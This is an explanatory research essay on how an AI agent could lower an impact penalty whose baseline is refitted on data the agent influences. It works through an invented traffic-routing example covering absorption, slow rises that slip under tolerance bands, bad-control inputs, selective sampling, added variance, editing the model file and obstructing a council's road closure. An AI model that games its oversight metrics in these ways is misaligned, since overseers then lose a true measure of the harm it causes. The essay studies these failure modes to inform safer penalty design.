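# An AI Agent's Incentive to Shape the Data Its Own Impact Baseline Is Learned From

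## What is an impact penalty, and why would its baseline be learned from data?

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's reward that lowers the reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. The size of the penalty depends on how the actual outcome compares with a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. If engineers keep re-estimating the baseline from data gathered while the agent is at work, the agent's actions affect both the outcome and the baseline, and the agent can be scored as harmless because the baseline has shifted toward the outcome it caused.

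The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A reward function covers only what its designer thought of. A robot that earns reward for carrying a box across a room loses nothing by knocking over a vase on the way, unless someone remembered the vase. Nobody can list every such vase in advance, so an impact penalty puts a general charge on disruption instead. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that fits most of the published proposals:

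reward at time t = R(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state of the world, R is the reward for the task, bₜ is the baseline state, d measures the distance between the two states, and λ sets the weight of that distance. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) had already proposed a penalty of this form, with the added condition that the task reward has an upper bound and the penalty does not, so that no amount of task success can outweigh unlimited disruption.

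### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works when only the agent changes the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy restaurant example to show what goes wrong otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent incurs a penalty for a loss it didn't cause. The agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before it reaches the customer, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

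The inaction baseline removes that problem. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, and in that world the customer eats the sushi too. But this baseline creates another problem when the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The agent's best policy is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed, which is usually called offsetting.

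The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is now penalized once for lifting the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the vase is also safe in the baseline and the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

A baseline that assumes the agent idled only on its last move misses delayed effects. If the agent places an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the comparison is made. When it breaks two steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had idled on its last move, so the baseline already includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with "inaction rollouts", which run both versions of the world forward with the agent idle and compare the futures.

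Even with the rollouts, an agent can lack a reason to prevent damage it has set in motion, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless someone shuts the door. The agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, and after that it has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues went back to the inaction baseline measured from the start, which does reward closing the door. Closing the door and re-breaking the vase are both cases of offsetting, but only the first is desirable, and Lindner and colleagues consider telling them apart an unsolved problem.

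So the agent's past effects can become part of the baseline even when a perfect simulator computes it. Learning the baseline from data adds a second way for this to happen.

The distance d needs a choice too. Relative reachability, the measure in the 2018 paper, looks at every state the world could be in and takes the average loss in how easily the agent can get there:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = average over all states x of max( reach(bₜ, x) − reach(sₜ, x), 0 )

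where reach(s, x) is close to 1 if the agent can get from s to x quickly and 0 if it cannot get there at all. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more states than breaking one, and costs more. Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. It charges the agent for any change, up or down, in how much it could earn on each of them. Both measures compare the options open in the actual world with the options open in the baseline world, so an error in the baseline goes straight into the penalty.

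### From a "do nothing" action to a forecast

In most of this literature, the designer supplies a "no-op", an action that does nothing, and a simulator computes bₜ from it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), the most ambitious test of attainable utility preservation among these works, takes this approach in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The penalty compares the value of each action with the value of the no-op. The paper scores side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have evolved had the game run by itself. On the task with randomly spawning cells, the penalised agent caused 39% of the side effects of an unpenalised one and earned 111% of its reward.

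Part of that penalty is learned. A neural network trains for a million steps to estimate the auxiliary values, then stays fixed while the agent trains under the penalty. The baseline is still the no-op, though, and Turner and colleagues write that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent".

Newer work mostly follows this pattern. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a scenario in which the agent takes no action as the common baseline in the side-effects literature. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the penalty in proportion to the rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designer either fixes that action in advance or takes it from a baseline policy.

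Now take the same penalty out of the game. An agent routes lorries through a town. Let y be the number of vehicles per hour on one residential road, which stood at 100 before deployment, and let b be a prediction of what that number would be without the agent. The agent earns reward for deliveries and pays λ · |y − b|. Suppose the counter on the road now reads 130. If b is 100, the agent pays 30λ. But perhaps a school has opened nearby in the meantime, and 12 of the extra vehicles would have come anyway. Then b ought to be 112 and the charge 18λ. (The numbers are invented.)

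Nobody can test which is right, because the town runs only once, with the agent in it. It also isn't clear what "doing nothing" means for a dispatcher. The lorries might stand in the depot, or the people who used to plan the routes might still be planning them, and the two readings give different values of b. Krakovna and colleagues concede in the 2020 paper that the right baseline policy is often not obvious, and they assume that someone has supplied it. Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

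Switching the agent off for a week would be of limited help, because by then car drivers may have found other routes to avoid the lorries, and some of them will keep to those routes. The town with the agent switched off therefore differs from the town that never had it. Armstrong and Levinstein chose as their baseline a world where the AI never starts because a signal fails to pass along a wire. They add in a footnote that people would then probably try turning it on again, so even this baseline depends on a forecast of what people would do.

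The forecast for the residential road has to cover what the former dispatchers, the commuters and the parents driving to school would have done, and the obvious data to use is the record of what they did before. The baseline b is then a statistical model trained on that record. Armstrong and Levinstein considered a related risk. In their setup the AI computes its penalty with its own probability estimator, and they asked what would happen if it altered the estimator or the way the estimator's inputs are processed. An agent with a learned baseline can also affect its penalty through ordinary actions in the town, because those actions can change the training data.

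### A comparison learned from logs

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a penalty with a learned baseline. A recommender system picks the items in a user's feed, and one that maximises engagement over a long period can gain engagement by shifting users' tastes towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. The penalty applies when the recommender moves preferences away from either the user's initial preferences or their "natural" shift, meaning the way they would have developed under a recommender that shows content at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

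No log records how the same user would have behaved under a different recommender, so the researchers trained a model to predict it. The model uses the items earlier recommenders showed and the choices users made to infer users' preferences, then simulates how those preferences would develop under random content. The experiments used simulated users, so the researchers could check the predictions against the truth.

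Carroll and colleagues estimated natural shift from 10,000 histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random among feeds that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content types 80% of the time and one of the narrow feeds the rest of the time. They chose this combination so that the logs would contain something close to the random recommender, but not exactly it. This assumption is fairly generous, since a commercial platform that has spent years optimising for engagement may have very little such data.

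The penalty worked in simulation. A long-horizon recommender trained inside the learned model without the penalty scored 6.40 on engagement, but −1.83 when judged by the preferences users would naturally have had. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.48 and the score based on natural preferences rose to 4.43.

Those figures use the true preferences, which are known only in a simulation. The learned model estimated the second score at 1.48 for the unpenalised recommender and 4.41 for the penalised one. The estimate was almost exact for the penalised recommender but much too high for the manipulative, unpenalised one, probably because that one took users further from anything in the logs. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, which is what Carroll and colleagues emphasise. But the error was large for the manipulative recommender, where accuracy matters most for a penalty. It also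 arose without any refitting, since they fit the user model once and propose the whole exercise as a check before deployment.

They also point out that the users in a real platform's logs "have already been biased by the previous policies", so a model that only predicts forward from their present tastes will miss damage already done. They therefore add a second model that infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, and a third that predicts forward from those preferences under random content. The resulting estimates were somewhat less accurate than the direct forecasts.

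Research on teams of learning agents faces a similar prediction problem. *MAGIC* (2026) trains a forward model to predict how teammates' futures would differ if one agent had acted otherwise. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates teammates' behaviour from data generated under the agents' current policies, so the estimate changes as the policies do. Neither method is an impact penalty (the second uses its comparison to reward influence), but both learn the missing half of the comparison.

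### Why refit after deployment?

The engineers in the lorry town could fit b once and leave it alone. They'd have decent reasons not to.

A baseline can become outdated as people's habits change. Carroll and colleagues don't use initial preferences as their only reference point, because people's tastes change anyway and a recommender that froze them would itself do harm. On the residential road, a baseline stuck at 100 penalizes the agent for the school traffic. The agent could then raise its score by keeping the parents' cars away, for example by timing the lorries to clog the approach roads at half past eight. This is the sushi problem again, because an outdated model gradually becomes a starting-state baseline as the town changes.

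The early records are also limited. Six weeks of traffic counts may include no winter and no closed bridge, so a model fitted to them has to extrapolate to both. Carroll and colleagues expect that real users would require much more data, and more varied data, than their simulated ones. They also warn that their counterfactual estimates can become less accurate when a new recommender puts users in situations far from those in the logs. A new routing agent may well do the same to a town's drivers, who have never shared the road with it. Meanwhile, the road counter provides new data every hour at no extra cost, and most engineers would use it.

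*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) already proposes adjusting part of a penalty during deployment. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, raises the penalty's weight, λ, after a harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones to hold the long-run rate of harm to a target the user sets. The method adjusts only the weight and still compares the agent's action with a designated cautious action, such as deferring to a human or doing nothing.

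Refitting b updates the other half of the penalty. The new model uses new counts from the residential road, all taken while the agent was already routing the lorries.

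## How can an agent lower its measured impact by changing the baseline's data?

Lindner and colleagues write the baseline as a function of the starting state, or of the state one step earlier. With refitting, the baseline in the lorry town becomes a function of the whole traffic record, and so of the agent's own behaviour. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, and let Dₜ be all the data available in week t. The agent then maximises

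J(π) = Σₜ [ Rₜ(π) − λ · |yₜ(π) − b(Dₜ(π))| ]

Take one adjustable part of the policy and call it θ, for instance the share of lorries that the agent sends down the residential road. As long as traffic is above the baseline, a small change in θ alters the objective by

dJ/dθ = Σₜ [ dRₜ/dθ − λ · dyₜ/dθ + λ · (∂b/∂D) · (dDₜ/dθ) ]

The designer intended the term in yₜ, by which fewer lorries mean less traffic and a smaller charge. The term in Dₜ comes from refitting. If the lorries raise the counts to which engineers later fit the model, b rises and the charge also shrinks. One vehicle fewer on the road and one more in the prediction are each worth λ to the agent. With a frozen baseline, the term in Dₜ disappears unless the model needs fresh readings from the town to make its predictions.

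A system can face the same choice without an impact penalty. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender system that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. It doesn't treat such shift as bad in itself, since a collision alarm that makes drivers brake in time also changes its own data. The narrower problem in the lorry town is that the change in the data reduces a penalty that was supposed to measure that change.

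The derivative shows only what would raise the score, and whether training would lead an agent to follow the term in Dₜ is a separate question. (Performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are later retrained on, has a derivative with a similar extra term.)

### One jump, refitted weekly

Suppose the agent raises traffic on the residential road from 100 vehicles an hour to 140 in week 1 and keeps it there, so Δ = 40. Set λ = 1. Every week the engineers refit the baseline by closing a tenth of the gap:

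b(next) = b + α(y − b), with α = 0.1

These numbers are invented, and everything computed from them below is an illustration of the arithmetic. No experiment stands behind it.

A frozen baseline stays at 100, so the agent's penalty is 40 every week, or 4,000 after 100 weeks. With the refitted baseline, the penalty is 40 in week 1, then 36, then 32.4, and so on. The total is about 261 after ten weeks and never exceeds 400. The traffic stays at 140, but the model's prediction rises toward 140. This is called absorption, because the agent's own effects become part of what the refitted baseline predicts as normal.

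The total of 400 is Δ/α, and it doesn't depend on how fast the agent makes the change. To see why, rearrange the update rule so that each week's gap stands alone:

y(t) − b(t) = [ b(t+1) − b(t) ] / α

Now add up the weeks. On the right, every intermediate value of b appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, which leaves

sum of gaps = [ b(end) − b(start) ] / α = (140 − 100) / 0.1 = 400

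The penalty uses the absolute gap, so the argument also depends on the gap never being negative. It can't be negative if traffic never falls and b starts at or below y. Each new baseline is a weighted average of the old baseline and last week's traffic, so b stays at or below last week's y, and this week's traffic is no lower. If traffic sometimes falls along the way, the absolute values of any negative gaps add to the total penalty. So λΔ/α is the smallest total penalty for any route from 100 to 140 once the baseline has caught up.

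A fixed total charge changes which projects are worth doing. Suppose the extra traffic earns the agent 5 more per week in deliveries, for ever. Against the frozen baseline, it would lose a net 35 every week, so it leaves the road alone. Against the refitted baseline, the charges total only 400, so the agent is ahead after 80 weeks. An agent that discounts the future by 1% a week still gains (500 in deliveries against 367 in charges), but one that discounts by 2% loses (250 against 339). If the agent doesn't discount, any lasting weekly gain, however small, eventually exceeds the charges.

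The example also shows how the two terms of the derivative offset each other. Suppose the agent sends 150 vehicles an hour down the road in week 1 before settling at 140. The ten extra vehicles add 10 to its penalty that week. They also raise the next baseline from 104 to 105, which reduces the penalty by 1 in week 2, 0.9 in week 3, 0.81 in week 4, and 10 in total over all later weeks. The agent's total penalty is therefore unchanged, even though residents have a worse first week.

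The stepwise inaction baseline avoids offsetting by penalizing each change only once, so penalizing a change for a limited time isn't a mistake in itself. Setting α = 1 in the smoothing rule comes close to this, because the baseline is then last week's traffic and the jump adds a single penalty of 40. Setting α = 0 gives the frozen baseline. Weekly refitting at α = 0.1 lies between the two, although the engineers who chose it were presumably thinking about the age of the data.

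With the stepwise baseline, traffic from a new school appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. But the smoothing rule doesn't distinguish parents' cars from the agent's lorries. If the school brings 12 vehicles an hour, the agent accumulates a penalty of 12/α = 120 for them before the model catches up, and the penalty for its own lorries fades at the same rate.

The other difference is that the agent is penalised if the road goes back to how it was. Once the baseline is 140, a return to 100 is a deviation of 40 and adds another 400 to its penalty. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its lorries where they are. If the council plans to close the road to through traffic, the agent also has a reason to obstruct the council, much as the agent in the restaurant had a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

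The total impact measured for the jump can depend on how the baseline is refitted. A plain average of the last 19 weeks also gives 400, but a model fitted to all the data since records began gives a total that keeps growing. If those records include six weeks from before deployment, those weeks always keep some weight in the fit. The gap in week n is then 240/(n + 5), and the running total grows slowly without limit. By week 100 it is about 709, compared with 4,000 for the frozen baseline.

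### When the pace of the change matters

The result that speed makes no difference depends on measuring impact by the absolute gap. Engineers might instead square the gap, so that large disruptions count disproportionately more, or ignore small gaps as noise. Both are ordinary choices, and under either one an agent can lower its measured impact by acting more slowly.

Suppose the agent spreads the rise over T weeks, adding Δ/T vehicles each week. The baseline follows at a distance, and the gap settles where the weekly refit closes as much of it as the weekly rise opens: α · gap = Δ/T, so gap = Δ/(αT). For a rise over 100 weeks that is 40/(0.1 × 100) = 4 vehicles. Under a squared penalty the agent pays roughly the square of this for T weeks,

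total ≈ T · (Δ/(αT))² = Δ²/(α²T)

which falls towards zero as T grows. For T = 100 the formula gives 1,600. Adding up the actual weeks gives 1,448, because the gap takes a while to build up to 4. Over 1,000 weeks the sum is about 158.

A tolerance band of 5 means the agent is penalized only for the part of a gap beyond five vehicles. The 100-week rise then incurs no penalty, because the gap never exceeds 4.

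| What the agent pays for | Frozen baseline, per week at 140 | Refitted baseline, sudden jump, total | Refitted baseline, 100-week rise, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Squared gap | 1,600 | 8,421 | 1,448 |
| Part of the gap beyond 5 | 35 | 251 | 0 |

The band is the worst of these cases. A gap of 5 corresponds to a rise of α × 5 = 0.5 vehicles an hour each week, so the agent could make the whole change in 80 weeks without penalty, and it need not stop at 140. After 1,000 weeks at that pace, the road carries 600 vehicles an hour and the agent has still incurred no penalty. The engineers meant the band to limit the total change in traffic, but it limits only the rate of change.

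A cap on the weekly charge has the opposite effect. If the cap is 50, the agent can send 500 vehicles an hour down the road in week 1. The gap is 400, the charge is 50, and the next baseline is 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 140. From week 2, the agent can run its 140 vehicles without charge. Engineers who discard outliers before refitting would remove week 1 and keep the surge from raising the baseline, but the same filter would miss the slow rise.

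The working paper *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes that an AI agent pay a toll, like an insurance premium, for every action with outside consequences. In one version, the toll for an action is the increase it causes in Φ(E), where E is total exposure so far. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do for the baselines above, and the tolls add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so splitting a large action into small ones doesn't lower the total. If Φ(E) = E² and E starts at zero, the total toll for 40 extra vehicles is 1,600 whether they arrive in one week or in a hundred. The squared gap lacks this property because each refit moves the point from which the next gap is measured. Chen assumes that an agent can't reset the state on which the toll depends by splitting actions, opening new sessions or working through other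 agents, and admits that naive designs fail this condition. With a refitted baseline, the reset happens every week as part of normal operation.

### Habits, records and noise

So far the model has used only past counts from the road. A more careful model would also use other facts about the town, and each of them would give the agent another way to affect b.

Suppose the engineers learned from earlier roadworks that every extra minute of delay on the main road sends 8 cars an hour down the residential road. They include the current delay in the model so that the agent isn't penalized for traffic diverted by the next roadworks. Now the agent's lorries slow the main road by four minutes. This diverts 32 drivers an hour to the residential road, and the agent sends 8 lorries an hour down it as well. The counter reads 140, but the model predicts 132 because it includes the effect of the four-minute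 delay. The agent is therefore penalized for only 8 of the 40 extra vehicles it caused.

Freezing the model doesn't help here, because the rule of 8 cars a minute was correct before deployment and still is. Only the input has changed. The effect can also outlast the delay, because some drivers will keep using the shortcut out of habit after the main road clears. If the engineers then add the number of regular shortcut users as an input, the model will predict the new traffic from a habit that the lorries created.

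Economists call such an input a "bad control". Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, define it as a variable that helps to predict how the outcome would have developed without the treatment, but that the treatment also changes. The main-road delay fits this definition. The correct input would be the delay that would have occurred without the agent, which nobody observes.

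Caetano and colleagues object to the usual advice to leave bad controls out, because it ignores the reason for including the variable. In the town, leaving it out would mean attributing the effects of the roadworks to the agent again. They propose estimating what the variable would have been without the treatment and using that estimate instead or, under stricter conditions, using only the variable's value from before the treatment. In their own application, to workers who lost their jobs, these methods gave effects about 30% smaller than either including or dropping the variable, so including a bad control can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it. An agent that could choose which variables to move would have reason to choose those that hide its effect. Caetano and colleagues also concede that in some applications none of the assumptions they consider will be plausible, and then the data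 can't be used to determine the size of the effect.

The forecasting tools that engineers would probably use share this weakness. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) describes a method developed at Google for measuring an advertising campaign's effect. It uses data from markets the campaign didn't reach to predict what would have happened without the campaign. The model selects these comparison markets using data from before the campaign, but its predictions depend on their current values, so the method assumes that the campaign didn't affect them. If Canada is a comparison market and an American campaign raises sales there, the prediction for America also rises, and the method underestimates the campaign's effect. A parallel street used for comparison would cause the same underestimate for the lorries if it took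 some of the diverted cars.

The agent can also change which cases enter the record. Suppose the engineers try to avoid the problems above by fitting the baseline only to hours when none of the agent's lorries used the road. Without the agent, half the hours are busy, with 130 vehicles, and half are quiet, with 70, so the average is 100. The agent sends 60 lorries an hour, but only in the quiet hours. The road now carries 130 vehicles every hour, and the baseline is also 130 because the only lorry-free hours are busy ones. The measured impact is zero, although the agent has added an average of 30 vehicles an hour. A model that accounted for the time of day would need data from quiet hours without lorries, and there have been none since deployment.

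Every count in that example is accurate, and the error comes from how the hours are selected. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, warns that researchers can make this error without noticing, through the way they collect data. For example, a study of how education affects wages might use only employed people, even though education also affects who has a job. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) describes the same error in a trial of community policing, where researchers may be tempted to look only at the places that carried out the programme. Whether a place does so depends on both the trial and hidden features of the place, so selecting only those places makes the two correlated. Whether an hour is free of lorries likewise depends on both the agent's timetable and how busy the road is.

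The agent can also lower its penalty by making traffic more variable, if the engineers scale the penalty by uncertainty. They might well do so, because a gap of 40 means less on an erratic road than on a steady one. The penalty becomes λ · |y − b|/σ, where σ is the usual spread of the weekly counts. Suppose b stays at 100 and σ is 5 before deployment, so that traffic of 140 incurs a penalty of 8 a week. If the agent instead alternates weeks of 165 and 115 vehicles, the average is still 140 and the average gap is still 40, but after a few refits σ rises to about 25 and the average penalty falls to about 1.6.

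A principled choice of distance can also introduce this kind of scaling. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions and under the baseline's, rather than comparing two single histories, so that chance events unrelated to the agent average out. They knew of nobody who had built such a penalty, but it would be sensitive to the spread of outcomes. For two bell curves of equal width σ, one standard measure of divergence is (gap)²/(2σ²), where the gap is the distance between their means. In this example, the divergence falls from 32 to 1.28 as σ rises from 5 to 25. This fall depends on refitting the baseline so that its curve widens too. If the baseline's curve stayed narrow, the agent's erratic weeks would make the two curves look more different.

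Uncertainty can hide a real effect even when no agent disturbs the data. Brodersen and colleagues simulated an intervention that had a real effect. The prediction grew less certain over time, and about five months after the intervention the 95% interval for the cumulative effect included zero. An impact penalty that applied only to statistically significant effects would stop applying at that point.

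Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner can also influence its future data. The learner predicts two random numbers, each centred on zero, and its error is smallest if it predicts zero for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make later data less noisy. Less noise helps this learner because it is scored on accuracy, whereas an agent under a penalty scaled by σ benefits from more noise.

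### Absorption, shaping and editing

An agent can change the baseline's data without anyone intending it. If a supermarket opens and the agent sends 40 vehicles an hour past the houses to supply it, the refitted baseline absorbs them whether or not anything in the agent represents the refit. An agent that chose its actions for their effect on b could produce the same traffic record. In principle, we can separate the cases by deleting the term in Dₜ from the derivative and checking whether the best policy changes. If the agent would have driven the same routes against a frozen baseline, the absorption is unintended. If it would have acted differently, the effect on the data partly explains what it did, and "deliberate shaping" is a fair name for it. "Deliberate" here means that the choice depends on the refit, and doesn't require the agent to have an inner life.

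It isn't always clear whether an agent is shaping its baseline. The overshoot to 150 and the 100-week rise are clear cases of shaping if the customers wanted all their deliveries at once. The agent that accepts a one-off cost of 400 for the sake of 5 a week is harder to classify. It does nothing specifically to move the baseline, but it goes ahead only because the baseline will move. A slow rise in traffic may also just mean that business grew slowly, so shaping can't be identified from the counts alone.

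Both differ from editing the model. An agent with write access to the file that stores b could set b to 140 directly and leave the counts unchanged. Access controls, checksums and a log of changes to the file help prevent or detect such an edit. They don't stop shaping, because the counts are genuine and the engineers run the refit themselves.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish altering a reward function's code from "feedback tampering", in which the agent influences how people train or update the function, but they count both as tampering with the reward function. Their test is whether the agent causes the failure of some condition that the user was relying on for the reward function to match what the user wants. Typically, the user relies on the agent to leave alone both the code and the feedback that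 trains the reward function.

In the lorry town, this has the odd result that plain absorption counts as tampering if the engineers rely on the agent not influencing the traffic counts, because a routing agent breaks that condition with the first lorry it sends. It seems right that the engineers should not have relied on such a condition, but then the fault lies in the decision to refit the baseline on those counts rather than in the agent's conduct. The agent could obey a rule against tampering only by not doing its job.

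### Which kind of Goodhart's law is this?

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort these failures into four kinds. They describe a regulator who has a goal but can only act on a metric. In the regressional kind, choosing the highest score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In the extremal kind, optimisation leads to conditions where the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the regulator's own action breaks that relation, and in the adversarial kind, another agent with different goals breaks it.

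Unintended absorption is causal. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and forgets that windmills slow the wind. They note that this can happen even when the regulator has understood every relationship correctly. The town's engineers are in the same position, because deploying the agent changes the traffic they meant to use to learn what traffic is like without it.

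Deliberate shaping belongs to the adversarial kind, specifically the variety that Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the formal version, the regulator adds the metric to the agent's existing goal. The agent then changes some cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. An impact penalty has almost the same structure. The agent's goal is to make deliveries, the designer adds a penalty for measured impact, and the overlooked cause is the training data, which was constant until deployment.

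Editing the model file is what they call metric manipulation, like a teacher changing grades. They class it as causal if the regulator does it and as adversarial if an agent working under a regulator does it.

Much of the discussion of Goodhart's law concerns a measure that is imperfect but fixed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as M = G + ξ, the true goal plus a discrepancy. If ξ follows a bell curve, selecting the options with the highest M does little damage. If extreme values of ξ are common enough compared with those of G, the options that score best on M tend to be worse on G. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, which is a learned score for a language model's answers. The reward model favours length because long answers tend to be informative, so a language model trained against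 it writes longer answers that are no better. The paper distinguishes this from active manipulation of the score, which, in its assessment, the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt. In both examples, the optimiser exploits a flaw that existed before optimisation started.

The refitted baseline may have had no flaw at the start. In week 1, it correctly measures the agent's impact as 40 vehicles. In week 60, the road is in the same state, but the measured impact is 0.08. A fixed measure, even a poor one, would give the same score in both weeks. Here, the agent's actions since deployment cause the error, which grows from zero to almost 40 vehicles.

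The usual fix for a poor measure therefore works badly. Engineers who distrust a forecast gather more data and fit it more closely, judging the fit by the difference between predicted and observed traffic. In the town, that difference is |y − b|, the same quantity the agent is penalized for. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the baseline track the road's traffic much better, but it also cuts the total penalty for the jump from 400 to 80.

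## When does an agent have an incentive to do this, and when would training find it?

In the lorry town, the agent can raise its score by changing the data its baseline is learned from. Whether a given agent has an incentive to do this depends on when the refits happen, which baseline the engineers measure its impact against, and which weeks count towards its score. A causal influence diagram can show these details.

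The diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises, and circles are everything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows may not form a loop, so a process that feeds back on itself, like weekly refitting, needs separate nodes for each week. For the residential road, the chain that causes the trouble is

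routes in week 1 → traffic count in week 1 → baseline for week 2 → penalty in week 2 → total score

Two other chains start at the routes, and the designer wanted both. One runs through deliveries to the score, and the other runs through the traffic count to the penalty in week 1. The new school has an arrow into the traffic count, but no arrow runs from the routes to the school.

### A test for incentives

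An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the score through the variable. The traffic count, the refitted baseline and the penalty all lie on such a chain. The school doesn't, because the agent can't affect it, even if the agent would gain from keeping it shut. An older definition ignored what the agent can do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation.

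The formal definition uses a hypothetical. Let U be the agent's total score under its best policy, and let U(X_d) be the score if the variable X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every best policy, some d gives

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

We can apply this to the town using the invented numbers from the previous section, with α = 0.1 and 40 extra vehicles that together earn the agent 5 a week. Suppose the agent must either add all 40 for the whole period or leave the road alone. Over 100 weeks, adding them earns 500 and incurs a penalty of 400, so that is the best policy and U is 100. If the baseline is instead held where it would have been had the agent left the road alone, and nothing else changes, the same policy incurs a penalty of 4,000 and scores −3,500, so the whole difference of 3,600 comes through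 the baseline.

Over 50 weeks, the extra lorries bring a reward of 250 and a penalty of 398, so the agent does best to leave the road alone and score zero. The inequality in the definition of an instrumental control incentive still holds, because the agent would receive a penalty of 1,602 if the baseline rose as though the lorries were running while actual traffic stayed at 100. The definition requires only that the two sides differ, so an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on its baseline and still have no reason to move it.

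In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention a related hypothetical from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that separates the two cases: would the agent choose differently if its decision had no influence on the variable? Over 100 weeks it would, because it adds the lorries only if the baseline follows them. Over 50 weeks it wouldn't, because it leaves the road alone either way. This test is the same as deleting the data term from the derivative. It requires the actual numbers, which the diagram doesn't contain, and *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its results don't help compare the strength of different incentives.

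A diagram is therefore more useful for ruling out incentives than for establishing them. Everitt and colleagues explain in their work on reward tampering that an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, not that it does. Suppose the engineers round the refitted baseline to the nearest hundred before they calculate the penalty. The diagram keeps the same arrows, but with traffic at 140 the rounded baseline stays at 100, so the agent gains nothing from the refit.

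### Removing the arrows one at a time

The chain through the baseline needs every one of its arrows, and common design choices remove different ones.

| Set-up | Chain from routes to score through the baseline |
|---|---|
| Weekly refits, agent scored over 100 weeks | Complete |
| Model fitted once, with no live inputs | Broken between the traffic count and the baseline |
| Model fitted once, with the current main-road delay as an input | Complete, through the delay |
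| Weekly refits to roads the agent can't affect | Broken between the routes and the data |
| The same, but diverted cars reach those roads | Complete, through spillover |
| Weekly refits for the council's reports, agent charged against the original baseline | Broken between the refitted baseline and the penalty |
| Yearly refits, agent scored over six months that end before the refit | Broken between the later penalties and the score |

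*Agent Incentives* gives the example of a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks. The system has an instrumental control incentive on its users' opinions, because it can influence them and they affect what users click. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, changing users' opinions no longer affects its reward. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model has to predict what the original user would click, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts. A model refitted to the latest clicks would fail this condition, and the recommender could again raise its reward by changing opinions.

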